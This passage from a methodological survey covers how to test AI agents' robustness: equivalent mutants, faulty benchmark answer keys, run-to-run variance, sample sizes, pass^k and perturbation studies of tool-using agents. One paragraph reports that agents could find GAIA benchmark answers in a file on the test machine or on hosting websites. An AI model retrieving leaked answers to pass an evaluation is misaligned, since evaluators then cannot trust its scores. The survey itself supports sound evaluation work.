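In mutation testing, the tester wants the change to affect the program's behavior, so the validity problem is reversed. Equivalent mutants cause trouble because they behave like the original program, so no test can kill them. Suppose a loop adds up the fees for three bags, starting its count at 0 and continuing while the count is less than 3. A mutant that continues while the count is not equal to 3 charges the same fee, because the count goes up by one each time and both loops stop when it reaches 3.

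If a suite kills K of M mutants, and E of the mutants are equivalent, then

mutation score = K / (M − E).

No tool can automatically compute E, the number of equivalent mutants, in general, because that would require a general equivalence checker. Leaving equivalent mutants in the score makes a test suite look worse than it is, while dismissing too many surviving mutants as equivalent makes it look better.

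*Veritas* (2026), a system for building and checking the tests that grade agents, shows how much can depend on this check. It ran the official tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, on 133 deliberately corrupted solutions, which serve as mutants. The tests accepted 44 and rejected 89. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer finds that 15 of the 44 do exactly what the reference solution does, and that another 19 behave differently but still meet the task's requirements.

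| Survivors the reviewer excludes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 / 133 | 67% |
| The 15 that are strictly equivalent | 89 / 118 | 75% |
| All 34 that complete the task | 89 / 99 | 90% |

The score is 75% under the strict definition, but 90% is fairer for these tests because a grader should accept any solution that completes the task. Either way, the ten remaining survivors are real gaps. If the reviewer had dismissed all 44 survivors as equivalent, the score would have been 100% and would have hidden those gaps.

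An agent rarely behaves in exactly the same way twice, even when given the original prompt both times. A mutant prompt is therefore equivalent only if it leaves the probability of each behavior unchanged, and checking this takes many runs.

### Errors in the original task

If the original task is faulty, an accurate paraphrase of it will be faulty too. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* and corrected the reference solutions of 24. Some solutions were wrong, such as one that charged a customer for two bags that should have been free. Others accepted only one of several valid results, as when two pairs of flights both counted as the "second-cheapest" option. A few corrections probably did not affect scores, because they only removed unnecessary lookups and the grader compares final databases. The researchers estimated that the faults limited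 scores to about 70%, which suggests that a correct agent would have failed about 15 of the 50 tasks.

The corrections changed the ranking of the models. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. Part of the gain may come from clearer instructions, because Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 left out necessary details, such as which of two credit cards to charge.

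In a robustness test, such faults can make a loss look smaller or create a false one. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 70% on sound tasks, but 15 of the 50 tasks are impossible to pass. Its measured success rate falls from 56% to 49%, so a loss of ten points looks like seven. If a task has two right answers and the test accepts only one, a paraphrase that moves the agent from the accepted answer to the other lowers its score, even though its answer is still right.

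Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing are worse still. In 38% of the original airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the test checks only that the database hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent that returns empty replies therefore scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. An alteration that stopped the GPT-4o agent from working at all would have raised its score by three points. *τ²-Bench* has the same problem. *Veritas* identified 24 airline tasks there (the match with Cuadron's 24 is a coincidence) on which the grader can't distinguish a correct run from an idle one.

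Even careful reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. Cuadron and colleagues read this to mean that a customer who keeps the flight gets nothing, so they consider a reference solution that pays such a customer wrong. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) argues that this reading and one that allows the payment are both defensible. Cao found seven airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* whose policy allows more than one answer, and the three models tested were less consistent from run to run on these than on the others. A tester could easily mistake that inconsistency for sensitivity to rewording.

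If the key is wrong, the tester should correct it. If the policy is ambiguous, they should clarify it, accept every defensible outcome or drop the task. Patching tasks one at a time can create new contradictions. Cao notes that the next version of the benchmark, *τ³-bench*, has opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the same unclear rule. Errors can also spread within a benchmark. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of nine benchmarks based on written policies, found that some wrong reference answers reappear in later tasks as steps the model is supposed to accept as given.

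Removing faulty tasks doesn't necessarily make agents look more robust. When Rabanser and colleagues restricted their tests to the 26 airline tasks without known faults, accuracy rose for all the agents, but robustness and consistency didn't reliably improve.

### A checking procedure

The steps below go from the original task to the final results. Steps 4 and 5 use ideas from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks.

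1. **Test the original task.** Run the reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. When *Veritas* tried this on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22. If the right outcome is to change nothing, also require evidence from the trajectory, such as a lookup of the ticket's rules. List every acceptable outcome.
2. **Write down when the change is safe.** For code, this means conditions such as "both sides are numbers". For a request, it means a list of details that must survive, such as names, dates, prices and words like "only" and "unless". Skip any case where the conditions are in doubt.
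3. **Make all the altered versions before running the agent under test, and check them automatically.** Run the existing tests on rewritten code and compare its outputs on varied inputs. For requests, use a program to check names and numbers and a second model to check the meaning, after measuring that model against human judgments.
4. **Have two people work through each altered task, or a random sample if there are too many.** They should do this without knowing how any agent performed. Revise or remove the task if they disagree about the right outcome.
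5. **Try the tasks on several other agents.** Their runs may reveal a valid solution that nobody listed, or a way to pass without doing the work. If every agent fails an easy task, suspect the task.
6. **Run the original and altered versions over the same period.** Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the first OSWorld. If the originals run before such a change and the altered versions after it, the agent gets the blame.
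7. **Review a random sample of passes as well as failures.** If the tester examines only failures and deletes the unfair ones, the unfair passes stay in and the agent looks more robust than it is. Remove a bad version for every agent, and report how many versions were removed and why.

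## Separating the effect of a change from variation between runs

Suppose a booking agent succeeds on the original request and fails on a carefully checked paraphrase. The paraphrase may have caused the failure, or the agent may have failed by chance. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with either wording, a tester who runs each version once has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of seeing the original succeed and the paraphrase fail. Over 100 such tasks, rewording will appear to hurt the agent in about 16 and help it in about 16 others. The tester has to estimate the success rate for each wording and test whether the two rates differ by more than chance would explain.

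### Why identical runs differ

A model normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens having a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness it uses. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, yet runs with identical setups still diverge, partly because computers round the results of additions, so a total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a small difference can change the choice of token only when two tokens are almost tied, but an agent's run contains many tokens, and one changed token is enough to make two runs diverge.

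Rounding causes variation between runs only when the order of the additions changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes these changes to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce different tokens alone and in a batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that keep the order the same for any batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the routines gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%.

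Few testers can use this fix, because the provider of a hosted model controls the servers. Rabanser and colleagues add that reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran each agent ten times on 500 coding tasks, and one agent's score at temperature zero still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Temperature zero may also be the wrong setting for the test, because an agent can perform much worse there than at the temperature people use. Another agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and only 20.4% at zero.

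An agent's total score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one agent. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Repeated runs of the original task also show which steps vary even when the task is unchanged. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes an analysis that ran a question-answering agent ten times on each of 739 questions and traced every divergence to the step where it began.

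### How many runs a difference needs

If an agent succeeds with probability p in both conditions, and the tester runs it n times in each, the measured difference has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 80% and n = 20, the standard error of the difference is 12.6 points. About 95% of chance differences lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so a difference has to reach about 25 points to be distinguished from chance, and a fall from 80% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

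Even this is slightly optimistic for so few runs. For single tasks, Mahmud and colleagues use Newcombe's interval, which is more accurate in small samples. With 20 runs of each version, a fall from 16 successes to 11 is still compatible with no change, and the interval excludes zero only if the count falls to 10 or fewer. If an agent succeeds in every run of both versions, the true success rates could still differ by up to 16 percentage points in either direction.

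A tester planning a study also wants a good chance of detecting a real loss, which statisticians call power. For 80% power, the number of runs per condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates on the original and altered tasks. Detecting a fall from 80% to 73.3% takes about 620 runs per condition if the tester pools all the runs. That is a realistic loss to plan for, since the largest average loss Mahmud and colleagues found was 6.7 points. Their 20 runs on each of 26 or 28 tasks gave them 520 or 560 runs per condition. Detecting a loss half that size would take about four times as many.

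Numerical scores can also vary enough between runs to hide differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They scored each result by the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time, and separating the agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These figures come from a single task, but published comparisons often use three runs.

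### Comparing within tasks

The figure of 620 runs applies when each run is drawn from one large pool of easy and hard tasks. If the tester runs the same tasks equally often in both conditions, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, leaving only the variation between runs of the same task.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 70% of the tasks, never succeeds on 10%, and succeeds half the time on the other 20%. Its average success rate is 80%, so the variance of a run is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 when all tasks are pooled. Within tasks, only the last group varies between runs, so the average variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the altered tasks vary about as little, the tester needs roughly a third as many runs when comparing results within tasks as when pooling them.

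This saving applies only to claims about those particular tasks. The intervals that Mahmud and colleagues report have the same limit, because they treat the set of tasks as fixed and only the runs as varying. To learn whether the same loss would occur on other tasks, a tester needs to add new tasks rather than repeat the old ones.

Some testers run each task once per condition and apply McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks that passed only in the original version with the number that passed only in the altered one. A split of 16 to 16 is no evidence of an effect, while 30 to 10 is strong evidence. The test can detect an overall loss, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) cautions that it treats each outcome as fixed and so doesn't measure how much a repeated run would differ. The test also can't identify which of the 30 tasks failed because of the change.

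### Fresh variants or repeated runs

A tester with 20 runs to spend on an altered task could use 20 different paraphrases once each, or one paraphrase 20 times. Mahmud and colleagues work out which is better for estimating the average success rate. With N variants and R runs in total, spread evenly, the variance of the estimate is

σ² / N + ν / R,

where σ² measures how much the success rate differs between variants, and ν is the average run-to-run variance on a single variant. Repeating a variant reduces only the part due to ν, while a fresh variant reduces both parts. For a fixed number of runs, using each variant once is therefore the most precise choice whenever the variants differ at all.

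For example, suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the possible paraphrases and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Then σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.12.

| How the tester spends 20 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 paraphrases, once each | 8.9 points |
| 4 paraphrases, 5 times each | 12.6 points |
| 1 paraphrase, 20 times | 21.4 points |

Repeated runs are better than new variants when the question is about a particular variant. If an agent succeeds on 16 of 20 paraphrases, with one run each, it may have an 80% chance of success on every paraphrase, or it may always succeed on 16 and always fail on four. One run of each is not enough to tell which. The calculation also leaves out the work of making variants. If two people have to check every paraphrase, rerunning a checked paraphrase may take much less work than adding a new one.

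### False losses from selection and scoring

Testers often keep only the tasks that the agent solves, since a task it always fails can't show a loss. This is reasonable if the baseline comes from new runs of those tasks rather than the runs used to select them. Suppose an agent solves every task 60% of the time, whether or not the task has been altered. The tester runs each original once, keeps the successes and records a baseline of 100%. The agent then succeeds on 60% of the altered versions, and the tester reports a loss of 40 points that the alterations didn't cause. Rerunning the selected originals would also have given a success rate of about 60%.

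The false loss is smaller if tasks differ in difficulty, but it doesn't disappear. If the agent's success rate is 90% on half of the tasks and 30% on the others, the tasks it passes in a single run are mostly easy ones. Its average success rate on those tasks is 75%, so the false loss is 25 points. Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved, but they avoided this error by running every agent 20 more times on the original tasks.

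Choosing the worst variant after one run of each also creates a false drop in the success rate. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten paraphrases, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. A tester who scores each task by its worst paraphrase would report a success rate of 11%, although the wording makes no difference. Rerunning the chosen paraphrase and counting only the new runs corrects this.

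A majority vote is also a poor baseline for measuring a loss. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna et al., 2026) compares runs on altered coding tasks with the majority result of 12 runs on each original. The shared baseline helps in comparing stronger alterations with weaker ones. But if an agent succeeds 60% of the time, the majority result will usually be a success, and 40% of later runs will disagree with it even if the task is unchanged. The paper also tests whether an agent's outcomes are perfectly consistent. Ordinary variation between runs is enough to fail that test, so a significant result doesn't show that the alteration had an effect. The paper's separate test for trajectories does test for an effect, because it compares a group of original runs with a group of altered ones.

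Rabanser and colleagues cap the success ratio at 1, which also makes a change with no effect look harmful on average. If two repetitions of an experiment on such a change give ratios of 1.05 and 0.95, the cap lowers their average from 1 to 0.975. Averaging over more repetitions doesn't remove this bias.

The bias depends on the agent's success rate. With 130 runs per condition, an unaffected agent that succeeds on each task 80% of the time has an average capped ratio of about 0.975. For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, the average is about 0.94, so the weaker agent looks less robust even though the change affected neither. Testers can avoid this bias by reporting the uncapped ratio with an interval around it.

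### Requiring every run to succeed

An airline may care less about an agent's average than about whether it gets the same request right every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 90% success rate on a task gets it right eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸ = 43%. To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

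pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With five successes in six runs, the estimate for k = 4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, which is too high on average.

Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can differ in pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight tries, averaged over tasks. It is 43% for an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task, but 90% for an agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. One agent in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* solved 34.4% of tasks in a single try and 15.5% in all five of five tries. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 0.5%.

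Robustness tests should compare pass^k across k variants of a request with pass^k across k runs of the original. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs of the original request will succeed on all eight of eight runs only about 43% of the time, so handling all eight paraphrases 43% of the time is not evidence that it is sensitive to wording.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combines repeated runs with variants. Its benchmark has 544 simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that keep its logic but change details such as the names or layout. The correct answer may differ within a family. The models answer in one turn without tools, so the benchmark tests models, not agents. From six runs of each question, the paper estimates the probability that a model would answer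 all four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, 16 runs in total.

| Model | Single try | All 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the stricter measure. Part of the drop occurs because one failure in 16 runs fails the whole family. If Gemini 4 Carbon had a 95.6% chance of passing each question, it would complete only 49% of families. It actually completed 80.5%, which shows that its failures are concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions with mixed results.

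Switching between variants does affect the results. Carbon answers 93.8% of individual questions correctly four times out of four, and four unrelated questions of that difficulty would give 0.938⁴ = 77.4%, close to its family score. A model's failure on one question is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will fail the others in the family. This could be sensitivity to irrelevant details, but some variants may be harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three.

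Selection affects these scores too. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it, so the scores probably understate how well models do on simple questions in general. The human score is biased upward, because the researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and then calculated accuracy from the same answers. People were 90.8% accurate on the questions that were kept and 80.3% accurate on all the candidates. If every question had been equally hard for people, this filter alone would have raised their accuracy from 80.3% to about 88%.

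### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A developer who updates an agent often has to decide from a limited number of runs whether to release it. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj allows three verdicts. The developer sets a minimum success rate and calculates a 95% interval for the agent's true rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

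Suppose the minimum success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The interval is 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100. Both intervals include 85%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85%, and the agent passes. An agent whose true rate is exactly 85% will nearly always get an inconclusive verdict, however long the developer tests it.

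Bhardwaj's rule for comparing an agent with its previous version returns "fail" only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum, such as ten points. With that minimum, the rule misses about half of true drops of exactly ten points, even after thousands of runs, because the measured drop is below ten about half the time. Bhardwaj's statement that enough runs will give the rule 90% power to detect a true drop of the minimum size therefore can't be right. Developers who want to catch ten-point drops should set the minimum below ten.

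Bhardwaj also estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. This is correct if the developer already knows that the old success rate is 90%:

n = [(1.645 · √(0.9 · 0.1) + 1.282 · √(0.8 · 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 101.

Usually, though, the old rate is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs. The number needed then roughly doubles, and it applies to each version:

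n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214.

Bhardwaj estimates that one check costs $25,000–75,000, assuming 100 runs for each of 50 test scenarios at $5–15 per run. With 214 runs per scenario, testing the new version alone would cost more than twice as much, although the developer could reuse the old version's results in later checks.

A sequential test can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Adding runs to an inconclusive result until it passes would produce too many false passes, so the stopping rule has to allow for repeated checks of the data. Bhardwaj uses a method by Abraham Wald that compares how well two fixed success rates explain the results so far. If the rates are 90% and 80%, the evidence for the lower rate starts at 1. Each failure multiplies this number by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The agent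 fails when the number reaches 18, as it would after five failures in a row from the start, and passes when it falls to about 0.105, as it would after 20 successes in a row.

Bhardwaj says this test takes about 52 runs on average if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. Wald's formulas give about 54 in both cases, so the saving over 101 runs is a little under half, rather than the two-thirds Bhardwaj reports for an agent that has got worse. The test takes longest, nearly 80 runs on average, when the true rate is about 85%. It also treats the 90% baseline as known, so measuring the old version takes additional runs.

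## Testing tool-using agents with altered instructions, documents and tools

Published tests of tool-using agents disagree less than they seem to about what harms agents most, because the changes tested differed greatly in severity and some also changed what a correct agent has to do. Gupta found that rewording requests lowered agents' scores by up to nine percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues report that most models handle failing tools well, while some do much worse when a question contains typos and slang. When Xu and colleagues removed facts from requests and put false statements in tool descriptions, agents' scores fell by about a quarter.

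### Judging a run by the state it leaves

Gupta's ReliabilityBench uses simulated calendars, travel bookings, support tickets and online orders. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a given date for a passenger called Bob. The database holds two flights that day, BA-200, priced at 500, and AA-500, priced at 300. After the run, a short program called the verifier checks for a confirmed reservation on AA-500 in Bob's name.

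Gupta defines a relation for such tasks as a pair of rules, (φ, ψ), where φ changes the task description and ψ makes the corresponding change to the required final state. If φ is a paraphrase, ψ leaves the required state unchanged. If φ replaced "Bob" with "Alice", ψ would change only the name on the reservation.

This makes testing less work because the same verifier works for every wording of a task. But the verifier misses errors in records it doesn't read. An agent that booked both flights for Bob would pass this test, since the AA-500 reservation would be correct and the verifier doesn't check for a second one.

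Two failures would also satisfy the relation, so Gupta reports how often each version passes. This is possible because the tasks are synthetic and have known answers.

### What ReliabilityBench measured

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures and revises its approach. Each agent attempted 20 tasks at three levels of rewording, with and without injected faults. Each combination was run twice, for a total of 480 runs per model across both scaffolds.

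Level 0 is the original request. Level 0.1 swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the details. Level 0.2 adds irrelevant text, paraphrases and corrections such as "Tuesday, no, Wednesday". Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% at level 0 to 88.1% at level 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. These figures are averages across both scaffolds and both fault settings.

For Gemini, successes fell from 155 to 141 out of 160 runs at each level. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the loss would be about 3 to 14 percentage points, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. The bigger weakness is that the test used only 20 tasks. Each task had eight runs per level, so two tasks whose new wording made the agent fail almost every time could account for all 14 lost successes. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate how common such wordings are.

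The levels are also hard to interpret. They depend on the kinds of edit, so replacing one word with a synonym can count the same as replacing ten. The benchmark defines paraphrases and corrections as level 0.3 edits, but the experiments included them at 0.2. Success fell most steeply between 0 and 0.1, where the edits were lightest. A level of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean a request is twice as far from the original as one at 0.1.

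In the runs with faults, 17.5% of tool calls went wrong. Half of these faults were timeouts or rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), and the rest were truncated replies, out-of-date data and replies in a changed format. Faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 points with ReAct and 10 points with Reflexion. ReAct's loss must have been smaller with the original wording. It averaged 97.5% there across runs with and without faults, so faults could have lowered its success rate by at most five points, from 100% to 95%. If the reported losses average over all three levels, faults did more damage when the request was also reworded.

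Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler scaffold, recovers better than Reflexion and that rate limits are the most harmful fault, but the evidence for both conclusions is weak. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 visible faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a gap that chance could easily produce. When Gupta injected one type of fault at a time, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with truncated replies and 75 with rate limits, so the ranking depends on a difference of four runs. The logs give some support to the second conclusion, since agents that hit a rate limit sometimes gave up instead of trying again.

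### Slang, failing tools and new formats

Rabanser and colleagues tested far more models, 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which agents browse the web, read files and run code to find a short answer.

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, missing capitals, sentence fragments and abbreviations such as "pls". In the airline tasks, the simulated customer kept up this style for the whole conversation. The format changes turned the field "flight_number" in a tool reply into "flightNumber" and the time "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM", and put them inside an extra layer of structure. They also renamed tool parameters, and the test software translated the names back before running the tool.

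The researchers set the fault rate at 20% of tool calls, but far fewer faults seem to have reached the agents. According to their pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call itself, up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%.

Only about 2% of calls would then return an error to the agent. An agent that made ten calls per run would receive at least one error in 19% of its runs, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it.

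Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows how much of its original success each agent kept after each kind of change, as a ratio capped at 1. The table gives these ratios for three models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the airline figures come from three other Princeton pages, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

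| Model and benchmark | Original success | Kept with faults | Kept with new formats | Kept with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5, airline | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, airline | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

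Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle real technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial rewording. Their results on GAIA support this. The 15 agents kept on average 97% of their original success rate when faults were introduced and 98% when formats changed, but only 82% when instructions were paraphrased. Individual agents kept from 66% to 100% with paraphrases, so paraphrasing distinguished between agents in a way the other tests didn't. GPT-5.2 was the exception on faults, which cut its success rate from 33% to about 21%.

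The airline tasks support the conclusion less well. Subtracting the GAIA results from the dashboard's overall averages suggests that agents kept about 97% of their performance with faults, 92% with new formats and 90% with paraphrases, so new formats did almost as much damage as paraphrases. The cap accounts for some of this apparent damage, and each ratio is rough because there were only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 19 tasks for a ratio of 0.92, and solving one more would have raised it to 0.97.

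These ratios don't measure an agent's quality. Claude 3 Haiku kept all of its success when the airline requests were paraphrased, but it had succeeded on only a fifth of the originals. On GAIA, it lost a larger share of its success to paraphrases than any other model. Accuracy doesn't predict the ratio well either. One agent that answered 68.5% of the GAIA questions correctly kept 77% of its success, while another that answered 34.4% correctly kept all of it.

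The same style of paraphrase does more damage on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because the airline agent has only a few tools, so it still tends to make the right call after a slight misreading. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step then builds on the wrong pages.

The paraphrases themselves may be part of the explanation. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A paraphrase names both France and Paris, which does two steps of the reasoning for the agent, and asks for "recent" data instead of data from the most recent census. The filter, as described, removed formatting debris and very short texts, so it wouldn't catch a lost detail. GAIA also requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a paraphrase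 that dropped a unit or a rounding instruction could turn a right answer into a failure.

The "format" test on GAIA also edited the questions. It put them in lowercase, added "please" and "thank you" and wrote dates out in full, but agents scored almost as well as on the originals. Since these small changes in wording had so little effect, the larger loss from paraphrases must come from the heavier edits, the lost details or both.

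Leaked answers are another possible cause. According to Princeton's dashboard, the researchers discovered before the final version of the study that agents could find GAIA answers in a file on the test machine or on websites hosting the benchmark. They cleaned the file and blocked the common sites. Any remaining copy, or a model's memory of the questions from training, would still favor the original wording, because a misspelled fragment is harder to match.

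### Missing, redundant and incorrect information

In AgentPerturb, published in October 2026, Xu and colleagues changed one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the notes on how to do the task, the earlier conversation or the tool definitions. Each change removed needed information, added irrelevant material or introduced an error, making twelve kinds of change in all. The table summarizes the instructions for making them.

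| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | An essential fact or the required answer format disappears | At least 300 words of backstory | A typo, or a tool name in the wrong case |
| Procedure notes | A necessary step disappears | At least 300 words of unrelated tutorials | A wrong argument name or numbering convention |
| Earlier conversation | A confirmed fact disappears | Small talk and unrelated topics | A misspelled name or file path |
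| Tool definitions | A tool or required field disappears | Three to six tools that don't exist | A misspelled tool name or description |

Some changes went further than these instructions. One rewrote a file-reading tool's description to state falsely that the tool could read only certain file types. Another directed the agent to an internal policy note when the task called for earlier company filings.

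DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the changes. A separate model then checked that only one target had changed, that the goal was the same and that the task was still possible. A simulated user supplied missing information only when the agent asked for it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the ten models tested, which could have given it an advantage. It lost only 4.4% of its score on one benchmark but 24.7% on the other, so any advantage was not consistent.

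All ten models used the same scaffold, Codex CLI, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across ordinary software applications and scores each as pass or fail. Every task had one original and twelve altered versions, and each model attempted each version once.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
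|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
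| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. The 20 comparisons aren't independent, because they share the same tasks, but if the changes were harmless, we would expect some comparisons to show no drop.

The losses of individual models are much less certain, especially on Toolathlon. An original score of 16 on 25 tasks means four successes, so GLM-5.2's relative loss of 56%, the worst on that benchmark, is only a rough figure. (GPT-5.6-Sol's 34.0 would be eight and a half successes, so that figure can't come from one pass-or-fail run of each of 25 tasks.)

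The most harmful kind of change differed between the two benchmarks, though only five models had separate scores for all twelve kinds on both. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedure notes were the most harmful, but several other kinds were nearly as harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was clearly the most harmful. After this kind of change, the agent may have to stop and ask a question.

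APEX-Agents tasks don't include an earlier conversation, so the model that wrote the changes had to invent one before altering it. Unless the original runs also contained an intact version of that conversation, the measured loss includes the effect of adding a conversation at all. The same applies to procedure notes that the researchers appended to the request.

### Capability is a weak guide to robustness

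Xu and colleagues compared each model's relative loss with its score on a general index of AI capability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Neither is statistically significant, since with ten models that requires a correlation of about 0.65.

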